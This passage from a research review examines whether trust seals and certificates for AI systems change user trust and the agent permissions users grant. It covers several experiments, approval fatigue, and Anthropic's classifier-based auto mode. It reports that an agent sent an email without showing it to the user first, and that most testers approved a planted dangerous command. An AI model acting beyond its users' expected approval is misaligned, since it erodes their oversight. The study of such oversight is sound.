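The experiments in *Beyond Black Boxes* compared people who saw a label with others who didn't. In the first two, participants imagined applying for a job at a company that used a fictional AI system, MyJob, to decide whom to interview. Some saw a "trustworthy AI" label with a short explanation. Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate the system's competence, its goodwill and integrity, and their intention to use such systems.

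The researchers recruited 128 people for the first study and 232 for the second through social media and similar channels, mostly in Germany. The second study added a more detailed label, which listed seven principles for trustworthy AI from a European Commission expert group. The third study used only the detailed label and added other fictional systems. Its 846 participants roughly represented the UK population. The table shows how much higher the ratings were with a label than without one. The figures for the first two studies are adjusted for how well participants said they understood AI.

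| Study and label | Competence | Goodwill and integrity | Intention to use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, simple label | 0.95 | 0.84 | 1.10 |
| 2, simple label | 2.06 | 1.53 | 2.21 |
| 2, detailed label | 2.63 | 1.97 | 2.46 |
| 3, detailed label | 0.79 | 0.94 | 0.64 |

These effects are large but vary in size. The first two studies used the same simple label, the same fictional system and the same kind of recruitment, yet the effect on competence ratings more than doubled, and the confidence intervals do not overlap. The third study gives the best estimate because its sample was larger and more representative. It found a difference in competence ratings of about two-thirds of a standard deviation, which is still at least twice the effect in the Swiss survey on a comparable measure.

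In the second study in *Beyond Black Boxes*, the detailed label raised trust significantly more than the simple one. Lins, Becker and colleagues report a similar result for cloud services in *A Design Theory for Certification Presentations*. Adding information about what had been assured made a seal more effective, provided people could process it easily. But the detailed label in *Beyond Black Boxes* listed principles and no test results, so an issuer with lax checks could print the same list and probably gain as much trust.

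### Seals that made no difference

Wischnewski, Krämer and colleagues (2024), in *In seal we trust?*, ran an online study of seals for AI systems and registered their plan in advance. In general, the seals did not affect participants' trust. Trust did rise when participants trusted the institution that issued the seal. It was also in this study that people most wanted verification, the kind of seal they understood least. (The robo-advisor experiment by Tausch and colleagues also produced a null result.)

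Studies of websites also often find no effect. *Shifting Factors and the Ineffectiveness of Third Party Assurance Seals* reports that neither a TRUSTe privacy seal nor a professional association's seal significantly affected trust in an online business, although both were easy to notice. Advertising the business's reputation did raise trust.

A seal can even do harm if people doubt it. In *Why So Skeptical?*, an online experiment with 757 people, Lins, Greulich and colleagues (2024) found that participants became sceptical when a web seal seemed unreliable or its issuer lacked credibility. Sceptical participants were more likely to suspect the website's owner of trying to manipulate them, and they felt less protected. The researchers suggest that so many earlier studies had favourable results because they often used well-known seals and introduced them positively.

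That criticism also applies to *Beyond Black Boxes*, although its label was new to participants. In the third study, people who saw the label read that a specialised foundation had awarded it after a panel of experts checked the system, and then rated the system's competence. Anyone who believed the text had good reason to give a higher rating, so the experiment measured the effect of reading and believing an explanation. A small mark on a set-up screen may have much less effect, since many users, like the shoppers in the eye-tracking study, may not notice it. *Beyond Black Boxes* did not check whether participants had noticed or understood the label, which it acknowledges as a limitation.

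### Rating the same system twice

The Swiss survey's design could have inflated the label's measured effect. Participants rated a system, read about a label and then rated the system again. They could easily have guessed what the researchers were interested in, and some may have raised their second rating to fit. No group gave a second rating without the label, so it is unclear how much of the rise came from the label.

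Blösser and Weihrauch, in *A consumer perspective of AI certification*, offer indirect evidence that people react more strongly when they can compare. They asked participants how much they would approve of different bodies certifying AI. In a pilot study, 302 people each judged every type of issuer. In the main study, 404 people in the UK each judged only one, and the differences between issuers were smaller. The researchers had also changed the sample and removed named examples such as KPMG, which may partly explain the smaller differences.

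This still doesn't explain why the experiments on AI seals had different results. *Beyond Black Boxes* found larger effects than the Swiss survey even though it compared separate groups.

### Who issued the seal

Wischnewski and colleagues' finding suggests that the issuer matters, and research on web seals partly supports this. The thesis *Third-Party Certification as an Online Point-of-Purchase Strategy* reports an experiment with 209 students in which a well-known seal raised initial trust in an unfamiliar retailer. But TRUSTe was also well known, and its seal made no difference in *Shifting Factors*. The foundation in *Beyond Black Boxes* had no reputation, because the researchers had made up the scenario, but its label still raised trust. A familiar issuer therefore seems neither necessary nor sufficient. Participants may care more about whether the issuer sounds competent and independent.

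In their main study, Blösser and Weihrauch told everyone that the issuer would test AI against the same international standards. Participants then considered eight uses of AI, from allocating social housing to pricing insurance, and rated their approval of one type of issuer on a seven-point scale.

| Issuer | Average approval |
|---|---|
| Government | 4.79 |
| Non-governmental organisation | 4.47 |
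| Commercial third party | 4.19 |
| The company itself | 4.17 |

The government scored significantly higher than the commercial third party and the company itself, and no other difference between individual issuers was significant. The researchers chose the UK partly because trust in government is low there, so the government's lead might be bigger elsewhere. The lead appeared for uses of AI in health and safety but not in social services or finance, which is the closest of these to an errands agent that makes payments.

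Participants approved of a company certifying its own AI about as much as they approved of an outside firm doing it. Blösser and Weihrauch suggest that people may not understand the difference. If so, a vendor could award itself an official-looking mark with little disadvantage compared with outside certification.

People express much stronger preferences when they can name any issuer they like. In the Swiss survey, 49 per cent said that a government should award the label, 37 per cent a non-governmental organisation, and only 5 per cent a company. These preferences may not hurt a private issuer such as AIUC much, because someone installing an agent doesn't choose among issuers and sees only the mark that the vendor has obtained. Blösser and Weihrauch's main study is closer to that situation, and it found that average approval of the commercial issuer was slightly above the middle of the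 scale. The study did not measure trust in the systems that the issuer certifies.

### Low and high stakes

The Swiss survey found that ratings rose more for high-stakes uses, and the researchers conclude that labels matter more there. The evidence for this is fairly weak. Ratings of the low-stakes systems started higher, so they had less room to rise. Trust rose by about 0.5 standard deviations of the individual changes in both cases.

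The third study in *Beyond Black Boxes* tested the effect of stakes more directly by randomly assigning people to high-stakes systems, which screened job and university applicants, or low-stakes ones, which recommended music and television series. It had enough participants to detect a small effect. Participants recognised that the stakes differed, but the label raised trust by about the same amount in both groups. Different stakes are therefore unlikely to explain the disagreement between experiments.

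It makes sense for a seal to raise trust equally at low and high stakes, because a certificate isn't stronger evidence when more money is involved. Higher stakes raise the level of trust needed before people stop requiring approval for an agent's actions.

### The trust tipping point

Another explanation is that seals help only systems that do not already look trustworthy. This explanation builds on *Two Worlds of Trust for Potential E-Commerce Users*, a study of 314 student website users. The paper argues that distrust takes mental effort, so visitors stop thinking about trust once a site seems trustworthy enough, a level it calls the trust tipping point. They then decide whether to return on other grounds, such as how useful or attractive the site is.

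*Stumbling over the Trust Tipping Point* (Adam, Niehage and colleagues, 2020) applied the idea to seals in a randomised experiment with 240 people. A seal made a website seem significantly more trustworthy only if the site was below the tipping point without it. *The Contingent Effects of IS Certifications on the Trustworthiness of Websites* (Adam, Lins and colleagues, 2024) found the same pattern in an online experiment with 191 people and a field experiment with 306. It also found that a certification did not make people more likely to register on a site that was already above the tipping point.

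This could lead careful researchers to opposite conclusions. Suppose the tipping point is 60 on a scale of 100, and a seal adds 9 points below it and none above. An unknown vendor's agent that people rate at 45 would rise to 54 with a seal, while a famous company's agent at 75 would stay there. Researchers who tested only the first agent would conclude that seals work, and those who tested only the second would conclude that they don't. Researchers who tested both equally would be looking for an average effect of 4.5 points, which they could easily miss with a small sample.

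The results on AI only partly fit this explanation. In the Swiss survey, willingness to use AI rose from 36 to 64 for hiring and only from 75 to 80 for price comparison. But trust in the low-stakes systems started at 67 on average and still rose significantly. In *Beyond Black Boxes*, people rated unlabelled low-stakes systems as more competent than high-stakes ones, yet the label helped both equally. Perhaps all these systems were below the tipping point, which may be higher for AI than for websites. But the theory can fit almost any result unless researchers establish the tipping point before they test the seal.

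If the tipping point applies to agents, it would encourage adverse selection, because vendors that people already trust would gain little from a certificate. The vendors with the most to gain would include honest newcomers, but also vendors that people have good reason to doubt.

### Good agents without a certificate

A seal can also affect trust in products that don't have one. In the third study in *Beyond Black Boxes*, each participant rated two systems. One group saw a certification label on the first system only, and the other group saw no labels. The researchers told both groups that the second system had no certification label.

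People who had seen a label on the other system rated the unlabelled one lower, at 3.92 for competence compared with 4.21 in the other group. Their intention to use it was also lower, at 3.03 compared with 3.32. Ratings of its goodwill and integrity did not differ significantly. The drop in competence ratings was a little over a third as large as the boost that the label gave to the system that had it. (The paper's description of the randomised order leaves it unclear whether everyone in the first group saw the labelled system first. If some did not, the estimate may be too low.)

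Suppose two programmers build a careful agent for running errands and give it away, but cannot afford to have it certified. A user who has just looked at a certified rival may trust their agent less, although nothing about it has changed. The user might keep approving every payment by hand or not install it at all, and so miss the benefit of a good agent.

Whether this loss of trust is justified depends on which vendors apply for certificates. It is justified if every vendor applies, because an agent without a certificate must then have failed the issuer's tests, but not in the earlier example, where mostly poor vendors applied. Scharowski and his colleagues point out that people can't tell from the absence of a voluntary label whether a product failed an audit or never had one.

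The spillover also gives good vendors a reason to apply, because they lose users if they don't. If many apply, a larger share of certified agents will be safe, and the certificate will become better evidence of safety. But vendors that can't afford the fee will then look worse, however good their agents are.

### More trust is not better calibration

In his dissertation, Scharowski describes the aim as getting people to trust or distrust an AI as much as its trustworthiness warrants. The Swiss survey cannot show whether the label brought people closer to that level, because its systems, like Pfeuffer's smart fridges, were hypothetical and had no actual error rate. A trust rating of 58 was therefore no more correct than one of 49. Ratings of MyJob can't be judged as more or less correct either.

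A label improves calibration if it helps people trust good systems more than bad ones. If good and bad systems are equally likely to have the label, it doesn't do this, even if it raises trust a lot. To study calibration, researchers have to vary how good the system is. Erlei and colleagues did so in their experimental market, and an experiment presented at CHI 2026 varied a system's reliability.

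The effect on the difference in trust is easy to calculate. Let *g* be the number of points by which a seal raises trust in an agent that has one. If seals don't affect trust in other agents, the gap between average trust in safe and unsafe agents changes by

*g* × [P(certified | safe) − P(certified | unsafe)].

If a certificate raises trust by 9 points, as it did for high-stakes uses in the Swiss survey, its effect on average trust in the two invented markets depends on which vendors apply. If every vendor applies, 90 per cent of safe agents and 30 per cent of unsafe ones get a certificate. Average trust rises by 8.1 points for safe agents and 2.7 for unsafe ones, so the gap widens by 5.4 points in favour of the safe ones. If mostly poor vendors apply, 18 per cent of safe agents and 24 per cent of unsafe ones get a certificate. Average trust then rises by about 1.6 points for safe agents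 and 2.2 for unsafe ones, which makes people slightly worse at telling them apart. A survey like the Swiss one would show the same 9-point rise in both markets.

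## How much autonomy users grant, and whether assurance changes it

A seal that adds 9 points to a trust rating matters to the errands user only if it also changes which permissions they turn on. Researchers have rarely measured whether seals do this. They have better evidence on what leads people to give AI agents more or less freedom, most of it from programmers and computer science students. One team has compared how much imaginary money people would entrust to investment software that was certified, formally verified or unassured.

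### Why programmers say yes

Coding agents often work on the programmer's own computer and, on cautious settings, ask for permission before they change a file, run a command or fetch something from the internet. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about how they respond to these requests. They used the answers to build a questionnaire and surveyed 115 practitioners, 107 of whom went on to the questions about permissions.

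| Response | Request or circumstance | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| More likely to allow | The agent only wants to read | 98% |
| | It runs in a controlled or isolated environment | 82% |
| | Its access has clear bounds | 81% |
| | They trust the tool or vendor from experience or reputation | 57% |
| | Safeguards restrict risky actions | 55% |
| Less likely to allow | The agent wants to delete files | 69% |
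| | The request doesn't fit the task | 67% |
| Would never allow | Access to sensitive data | 62% |
| | Access to email or other personal information | 59% |
| | Full administrator rights | 56% |

The most popular reasons concern the damage an agent could do rather than how good it is. An agent that can only read files can't delete any, however poor its judgement. Trust in the vendor or a certificate can only raise the estimated chance that the agent is safe. These practitioners seem to find it easier to limit the possible damage.

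Most of this group would not turn on the email switch on the errands agent's set-up screen, since 59 per cent would never grant that kind of access. But a coding agent rarely needs email access, so they lose little by refusing.

Certificates do not appear among the reasons. The closest reason is trust in a vendor's reputation, which one interviewee mentioned along with safeguards around dangerous operations. The survey is inconclusive, though, because its options came from the interviews. A respondent who cared about certificates could only have said so in an "Other" box, and those boxes drew just 21 answers across seven questions. Certificates may also have already limited which agents the programmers could use. If a company's security department requires a certificate before staff can install an agent, programmers will use only certified agents and have no reason to mention certificates.

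Users sometimes approve permission requests without judging the agent. Among respondents, 48 per cent said they read the requests carefully, 34 per cent said they skim them and 21 per cent said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee described dropping almost all review when they had three hours to deliver something. Salerno and colleagues therefore warn tool makers not to treat repeated approval as a sign that the user wants the agent to have more freedom, since it may come from fatigue or a deadline. These findings are self-reported, and the researchers recruited through professional contacts and social media, which may have attracted people with strong opinions about permissions.

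### The email nobody had checked

In *Assistant or Actor?*, Pochampally, An and Chen (2026) observed 20 computer science undergraduates as each spent about 45 minutes using OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can read and write files, run commands and send messages. The students gave it five everyday tasks and rated it after each one on scales from 1 to 5.

| Task | Success | Trust | Wish to approve first |
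|---|---|---|---|
| Find a payment deadline in a folder | 4.80 | 3.90 | 2.85 |
| Write and send an email to a professor | 3.70 | 3.10 | 4.65 |
| Compare three internship offers | 4.70 | 3.95 | 2.50 |
| Plan a two-day schedule | 4.30 | 3.85 | 2.55 |
| Check that an assignment is ready to submit | 4.80 | 3.80 | 2.40 |

When asked what had been confusing or risky, all 20 students mentioned that the agent had sent the email without showing it to anyone first. Most thought the email was adequate or good. The researchers call this reaction "delegation regret," in which the user accepts that the agent did the job competently but wishes it had asked first. One student had told the agent to send the email once it was written, and still thought it should have stopped for a review.

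Students felt the least need to approve the assignment check, even though it had the highest stakes of the five tasks. Handing in the wrong file could hurt their grade, but the agent only told them which file to submit, so they could still look at it and catch a mistake first. They had no such chance once the email was sent. This agrees with the earlier rule for dropping approval, which counts only losses that approval would have prevented.

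Pochampally and colleagues conclude that people withdraw trust when an action is irreversible and other people can see it, and that high stakes alone are not enough. They concede that the email differed from the assignment check in several ways, so they can't say which one mattered. The email also got the lowest rating for success, so part of the drop in trust may reflect the weaker result. The weaker result is a less convincing explanation for the wish to approve, since the students complained about the missing preview.

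Afterwards, when the students chose the safeguards they wanted, 15 of the 20 asked for better previews, 13 for stronger confirmation prompts and 13 for "better security guarantees". The last option was the closest any student came to asking for an assurance claim, though those who chose it might have meant a technical limit or a promise from the developer. A certificate would not have met the most common request, because those students wanted to see the specific email before it was sent. The researchers recorded these preferences in a session with a test account and invented documents, and did not measure which permissions students would set on their own computers.

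### When the agent asks for too much

Mistakes can also change what people allow. *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) reports a study in which 205 people in the United States imagined training a futuristic personal assistant. In 20 scenarios, such as booking travel, the assistant asked to pass items of personal data to other software. For each item, participants could always share it, share it this once, withhold it this once or never share it. In five of the scenarios, the assistant made a mistake and also asked for data it did not need.

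| Participants who chose the option at least once | Agent asked only for necessary data | Agent also asked for unnecessary data |
|---|---|---|
| "Always share" | 82.8% | 74.4% |
| "Never share" | 68.0% | 78.8% |

Some people became less willing to give the assistant a standing permission when it asked for too much. The fall in "always share" may be exaggerated, because participants saw fewer scenarios with mistakes and so had fewer chances to choose it in those scenarios. The increase in "never share" is more convincing, because it happened despite fewer chances to choose it.

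A mistake can only have this effect on people who notice it. Participants shared unnecessary items 78 per cent of the time when they wrongly believed the assistant needed them, compared with 38 per cent when they correctly identified them as unnecessary. Wu and colleagues had primed everyone with questions about privacy and added a warning to every decision, yet nine in ten participants gave away unneeded data in at least 15 per cent of the requests they saw. People at home, without a warning on every screen, would probably notice fewer of these mistakes.

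Participants' choices also depended on the subject. They chose "always share" for 56 per cent of entertainment items and 22 per cent of finance items. Students and programmers likewise decided separately for each action.

### What users approve in practice

In February 2026 the AI company Anthropic published records of how people ordinarily use Claude Code, its coding agent. New users had every action approved automatically in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. The share rises to over 40 per cent with experience, according to the summary posted as CFA UK's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* puts that experience at roughly 750 sessions.

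Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often. Interruptions rise from 5 per cent to about 9 per cent of turns as users gain experience, according to the copy of the study in The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026). A turn is the agent's work in response to one message. Users seem to stop approving each step and let the agent work until something looks wrong. On the five-level scale, they move from approver towards observer, though they remain more active than "observer" suggests.

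Anthropic's researchers interpret the gradual change as a steady accumulation of trust. The longest uninterrupted stretches of work support this reading, growing smoothly from under 25 minutes to over 45 in three months, without jumps when new models came out. But the researchers also note that Claude Code asked for manual approval by default, so some users may just have finally changed a setting they never liked. There is also a selection effect, since people who distrust an agent are unlikely to use it 750 times. The experienced group would therefore look more trusting even if no individual had changed their mind. Neither alternative explanation involves a certificate, and the records do not include users' reasons.

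Later figures suggest that many users barely look at what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts, compared with 93 per cent in an earlier company count cited by Salerno and colleagues. Most commands are harmless, so a high approval rate is not a problem in itself. But the same users reject 39 per cent of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks, so they can say no when they find a question worth reading. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission prompts switched off.

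Anthropic also tested how well people catch a bad request. An outside firm hired 1,053 testers, telling them only that it was a coding study. Partway through each session, the firm replaced one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused it. Testers blocked about 17 per cent of these commands early in a session, but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. They might have been more careful on a real project, because they had nothing of their own to lose in the practice environment. Anthropic also had a commercial reason to show that manual approval works badly, because the same announcement introduced a replacement for manual approval.

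If the figure is even roughly right, it lowers the threshold for dropping approval. Suppose the errands user catches 13.6 per cent of bad payments. A bad payment costs £40, so approval saves only 0.136 × £40, about £5.40, each time the agent is about to make one. With £10 of time to gain, the threshold falls from 80 per cent to 5.4/15.4, or 35 per cent. A user who approves without reading has less time to gain, and if that time is worth only £2, the threshold is 73 per cent. In both cases, such a user has less to lose by turning approval off than a careful user does, and so needs less assurance from a certificate.

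### When the vendor changes the default

The replacement, auto mode, uses a second AI system to check each action, let safe ones through and block those it considers dangerous. Anthropic made it the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026, and has since announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. Users can switch back, and those who had already chosen a default keep it unless they accept an offer to change.

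For everyone else, the agent's autonomy went up because the vendor changed a setting. Anthropic justified the change by citing its own tests, an evaluation by Trajectory Labs, and two weeks of simulated attacks by the safety firm Apollo Research. These results helped raise the autonomy of a widely used agent without any user having to read them or trust a seal. Anthropic commissioned and published the tests itself, so users who keep the default are relying on the vendor's judgement of its own evidence.

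The change also makes future usage records harder to interpret. If automatic approval doubles after August, most of the increase could come from people who never opened the settings.

### A robo-advisor and an imaginary inheritance

None of these studies varied whether the agent had a certificate or a proof. The closest experiment that did is by Tausch and colleagues. In it, 520 people in Germany imagined that they had inherited 100,000 euros, then went to an online bank and met one of four advisors. Three groups got a robo-advisor called FinBot, which came with either no assurance, a certificate from the inspection body TÜV, or a formal proof that it takes clients' preferences into account. The fourth group got Holger Müller, a human advisor trained to chamber of commerce standards.

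The procedure was otherwise the same for everyone. The advisor asked about the participant's experience and preferences, then presented a portfolio of government bonds, property funds, shares and cryptocurrencies. Participants chose how much of the 100,000 euros the advisor should invest. The rest would go into a savings account and lose value through inflation and charges. Since the advisor would then manage the invested money by itself, the sum directly measures how much autonomy participants said they would grant.

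| | FinBot, no assurance | FinBot, certified | FinBot, verified | Human advisor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 129 | 130 | 133 | 128 |
| Mean sum (euros) | 51,673 | 54,454 | 56,020 | 59,696 |
| Median sum (euros) | 50,000 | 50,000 | 65,000 | 62,500 |
| Handed over nothing | 5.4% | 6.2% | 7.5% | 3.1% |
| Trust (1 to 5) | 3.16 | 3.06 | 3.04 | 3.27 |
| Felt understanding (1 to 5) | 2.95 | 3.16 | 3.30 | 3.25 |

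The mean sums for the three versions of FinBot rose in the predicted order, but the differences were not statistically significant (*p* = .538). If assurance had no effect, more than half of such experiments would still produce differences at least this large. Trust did not differ significantly either, and the small differences in trust were opposite to the predicted direction.

The only clear effect was on how well participants felt they understood the system, which they rated with statements such as "I have an idea of how [the system] works". Ratings were about half a standard deviation higher for the verified FinBot than for the one without assurance. But participants who felt they understood their advisor better did not hand over much more money (the correlation was 0.17).

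The human advisor received the most money. The paper reports that he received significantly more than the three FinBots taken together, but its statistics fit a comparison with the unassured FinBot alone, which received about 8,000 euros less than he did.

### Was verification decisive?

The paper's title asks whether formal verification is "decisive for investment behavior", and the discussion section leans towards yes. According to that section, verification seems to affect how much money people hand over, and seals may influence people unconsciously, which might explain why assurance changes behaviour but not trust. This explanation is premature because the experiment has not established that there is a difference to explain.

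It hasn't ruled one out either. People's sums varied a great deal, with a standard deviation of about 31,400 euros, and each group had about 130 members. The standard error of the difference between two groups, which is roughly how far it would typically stray by chance, is therefore

31,400 × √(1/130 + 1/130) ≈ 3,900 euros.

For an 80 per cent chance of finding a real difference at the usual 5 per cent significance level, that difference has to be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors:

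2.8 × 3,900 ≈ 11,000 euros.

The verified FinBot received 4,346 euros more than the unassured one, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 3,300 euros less to about 12,000 euros more. The data are consistent with no effect and also with one large enough to matter to any bank. If the true effect were 4,346 euros, an experiment of this size would detect it only about one time in five. A reliable test would need about 820 people per group.

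The median sum given to the verified FinBot was 15,000 euros higher than in the other two FinBot groups. This is the strongest-looking evidence for verification, but medians are unstable in data like these because people favour round numbers. If just over half of a group enters 50,000 or less and nearly everyone else enters 65,000 or more, the median is 50,000, but it jumps to 65,000 if a handful of people change their minds. Tausch and colleagues also compared the rank order of the sums, which suits uneven data better than comparing means, and found no significant difference (*p* = .417). Ten people gave nothing to the verified FinBot, compared with seven for the unassured one. That difference is within the range of chance, but it does not suggest that verification gave a decisive advantage.

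The researchers argue that a few very small investments may have hidden an effect. The smallest sum anyone invested with the unassured FinBot was 5,000 euros, compared with 50 or 100 in the other groups. But raising one person's investment from 50 euros to 5,000 would add only 38 euros to the mean of a group of 130.

### From trust to money

Trust explained 24 per cent of the variance in the sums participants handed over, a correlation of about 0.49. That is fairly strong for research of this kind and supports the assumption that trust is related to the autonomy people grant, but it doesn't show which causes the other. Participants seem to have rated their trust just after typing in the sum, so some may have adjusted the rating to match. Other factors account for the remaining 76 per cent, perhaps including appetite for risk, since people who thought the portfolio risky handed over less,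 whoever was managing it.

The correlation gives a rough idea of how much a seal could achieve. In the Swiss survey, the label raised trust by about 0.2 to 0.3 standard deviations. If trust drives the sum, and the link is as strong as it was here, a rise of that size should add between

0.49 × 0.2 × 31,400 ≈ 3,100 euros and 0.49 × 0.3 × 31,400 ≈ 4,600 euros.

Both figures are well below what the experiment could reliably detect, so a label could raise trust in one study and appear to have no effect on money in another without the studies contradicting each other. That can't fully explain the result here, because trust in FinBot did not rise.

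Several features of the experiment may have kept participants from granting more autonomy. The money was imaginary and participants received about 3 euros whatever they decided, so they had no financial reason to study a certificate. Each person also saw only one advisor, so they could not compare versions with and without assurance.

The descriptions of FinBot were also unusually open about the limits of each assurance. The text about the TÜV certificate said that FinBot met the necessary standards and followed appropriate processes, but that this did not ensure it worked correctly. The text about the proof said that FinBot would reliably deliver the results it was supposed to, but that nothing ensured appropriate standards and processes in its work. A participant could reasonably have decided that neither assurance was worth much. A bare "certified" mark on a set-up screen, with no limits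 stated, could have a larger effect, partly because people would assume it guaranteed more.

Many participants may also have taken no notice of the certificate or the proof. The researchers excluded people who could not say who had managed their portfolio, but this does not show that the rest remembered either one. Formal verification was probably new to most of them, and the study did not explain it at length. Tausch and colleagues planned a follow-up to correct some of these problems. It would use incentives to give the decision real stakes, make the choice of sum less open-ended, and explain more fully what a proof means.

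### After a gain or a loss

At the end of the experiment, participants learned how their investment had done over five imaginary years. Half, chosen at random, had gained 10 per cent a year, and the other half had lost 3 per cent a year. The result affected their opinion of the advisor far more than any certificate or proof. Trust was 1.25 standard deviations higher after a gain than after a loss. Ratings of the advisor's dependability, on a scale from 1 to 7, averaged 4.91 after a gain and 3.42 after a loss. The three FinBots' initial ratings had been within 0.04 of one another.

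The researchers consider this a problem, because returns depend heavily on the market and are weaker evidence of an advisor's quality than a proof is. The participants' response is partly defensible, because the message attributed the result to the advisor's strategy as well as the market, and so did contain information about how good the advisor was. The gain was also much larger than the loss. At 10 per cent a year, 50,000 euros grows to about 80,500 after five years, while a loss of 3 per cent a year leaves about 42,900.

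Tausch and colleagues found no clear sign that a certificate or proof backfired after a loss. They had expected it to, because people who had been promised more would feel more let down. The fall in trust differed somewhat between the four advisors (*p* = .038), but follow-up comparisons found no two that differed, and mistrust and dependability showed no such pattern. The researchers suggest that trust in the human advisor may have fallen the most because it had started highest.

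## Overreliance and disappointment after use

The people who invested with FinBot saw only one result, and it changed their trust far more than any certificate or proof had. Someone who uses an errands agent sees results every day. People seem to learn how good a system is when it makes frequent, visible mistakes. A misleading certificate for such an agent would do little lasting harm if users quickly noticed the mistakes and went back to approving payments themselves. They have much less to learn from when an agent fails once in a hundred errands.

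### A certified system that makes mistakes

In their CHI 2026 experiment, Wischnewski, Scharmann, Ridder and Krämer tested how a system's certification and actual performance together affect trust and vigilance. According to OwnYourAI's *Certified But Imperfect*, a summary of their paper, 644 online participants used an AI system to identify bacterial infestation. The system was either certified or not, and either reliable or unreliable. The researchers measured trust and vigilance before and after use. The system only gave advice, so it was not an agent.

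Before use, participants trusted the certified system more and were less vigilant towards it. After use, both depended mainly on how reliable the system had been, and the certificate no longer directly affected either. RC Trust's *Newsletter 2026_02* (2026), from the lead author's research centre, reports more cautiously that certification and system quality jointly influenced users' judgements. OwnYourAI sells advice on certification, so the details of its summary deserve less confidence than the broad pattern.

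A careful user should also give the certificate less weight as they see more of the system's answers. Suppose good systems answer correctly 90 per cent of the time and bad systems 60 per cent, and that an issuer certifies 90 per cent of good systems and 30 per cent of bad ones. By Bayes' rule, the certificate multiplies the odds that a system is good by 0.9/0.3, or 3. Each correct answer multiplies them by 0.9/0.6, or 1.5, and each wrong answer by 0.1/0.4, or 0.25. Three correct answers raise the odds slightly more than the certificate does, and one wrong answer more than cancels the certificate's effect.

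After 20 answers, the certificate hardly matters. If a user starts with even odds that a system is good and it gets 12 of the 20 right, the odds fall to about 1 to 500 without a certificate and 1 to 170 with one. Either way, the user should conclude that the system is bad. Users can draw this conclusion only if they find out which answers were wrong.

In the 2019 paper *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach asked people to predict the outcomes of speed dates with help from a model. They varied the model's stated accuracy and the accuracy participants observed. Both affected trust, measured partly by how often participants changed their predictions to match the model's. The effect of the stated accuracy could also depend on the accuracy participants had observed.

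A stated accuracy is easier to check than a certificate. A user who is told that a model is right 90 per cent of the time and then sees it get 12 of 20 answers right has good reason to doubt the figure. The word "certified" gives no number, so users assume one. If the model falls short of it, they may feel misled, even though the certificate didn't include that figure.

### Expectation violation

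An expectation violation is a difference between how a person expected a system to perform and how it did. In the bacteria experiment, an unreliable system violated expectations more when it was certified, and this larger disappointment was associated with lower trust. *Trust in AI is dynamically updated based on users' expectations*, a study in which people used AI advice to spot deepfakes, also treats trust as changing when people compare a system with their expectations.

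Trust can fall further in a certified system than in an uncertified one without ending up lower. Suppose people rate their trust in a certified system at 70 out of 100 and in an uncertified one at 60, and both ratings drop to 40 after a run of mistakes. The certified system has lost 30 points and the other only 20, but people now trust them equally. The certified system would be worse off for having the certificate only if its rating fell below 40.

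OwnYourAI reports an indirect effect, in which the certificate was linked to greater disappointment and disappointment to lower trust. The researchers could randomly assign who saw a certificate, but not who felt disappointed. Some participants may have felt more disappointed and given lower trust ratings because they were critical by temperament. The result is consistent with the idea that certificates can backfire, but it is weaker evidence than a direct comparison of trust after use would be.

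FinBot's certificate and proof did not clearly backfire after a loss, perhaps because they had not raised trust in the first place. Participants could also blame the market for the loss, while someone who watches a system misidentify bacteria has little to blame except the system.

### Following correct advice

The certificate also had an apparently helpful effect. When an unreliable system was certified, people followed its correct advice more often. The researchers measured this with relative AI reliance (RAIR), one of a pair of measures by Schemmer and colleagues. *Emerging Reliance Behaviors in Human-AI Content Grounded Data Generation* (2024) describes the pair as covering reliance on the AI and reliance on oneself.

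Both measures compare a person's answer before seeing the advice with the answer afterwards. RAIR covers only cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right:

RAIR = (times the person switched to the correct advice) / (times the person was wrong and the advice was right)

Its counterpart, relative self-reliance or RSR, covers cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong:

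RSR = (times the person kept the correct answer) / (times the person was right and the advice was wrong)

Someone who copies every answer the AI gives has a RAIR of 100 per cent and an RSR of zero. A rise in RAIR could therefore mean that people recognise good advice better, or just that they accept more advice of every kind. RSR helps distinguish the two.

In an invented example, a person judges whether each of 100 images shows an infestation. Without a certificate, the person's RAIR is 50 per cent and RSR is 80 per cent. With a certificate, the person checks less and accepts more advice, so RAIR rises to 75 per cent and RSR falls to 40 per cent. The table applies these rates to two systems.

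| | Unreliable system | Reliable system |
|---|---|---|
| Both right at first | 45 | 60 |
| Only the system right | 20 | 28 |
| Only the person right | 20 | 5 |
| Both wrong | 15 | 7 |
| Final answers right without a certificate | 71 | 78 |
| Final answers right with a certificate | 68 | 83 |

With the unreliable system, the certificate leads the person to accept five more correct answers and eight more wrong ones, so the final score falls by three even though RAIR rises by half. The same general increase in compliance helps with the reliable system, because that system is seldom wrong when the person is right.

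OwnYourAI describes the higher RAIR as more appropriate reliance, but that conclusion is premature without the matching figure for wrong advice. Participants were less vigilant towards certified systems before use, so some of them may also have accepted more mistakes. That would also explain why participants followed a certified system's advice more but trusted it less by the end. They may have accepted advice readily in the early rounds, before the mistakes had added up.

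People who use an agent often can't choose which of its decisions to follow. *Human-in-the-Loop User Feedback Affects Perceived Accuracy and Trust, but Task Subjectivity Matters* (2026) distinguishes cooperative tasks, where users decide case by case how much to use a system, from delegative ones such as autonomous driving, where they must trust the system as a whole or not at all. An errands agent's task is cooperative when it drafts payments for approval. Turning the payment switch on makes the task delegative, and the user's RSR for payments drops to zero because they can no longer reject a wrong one.

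### When a mistake happens and how bad it is

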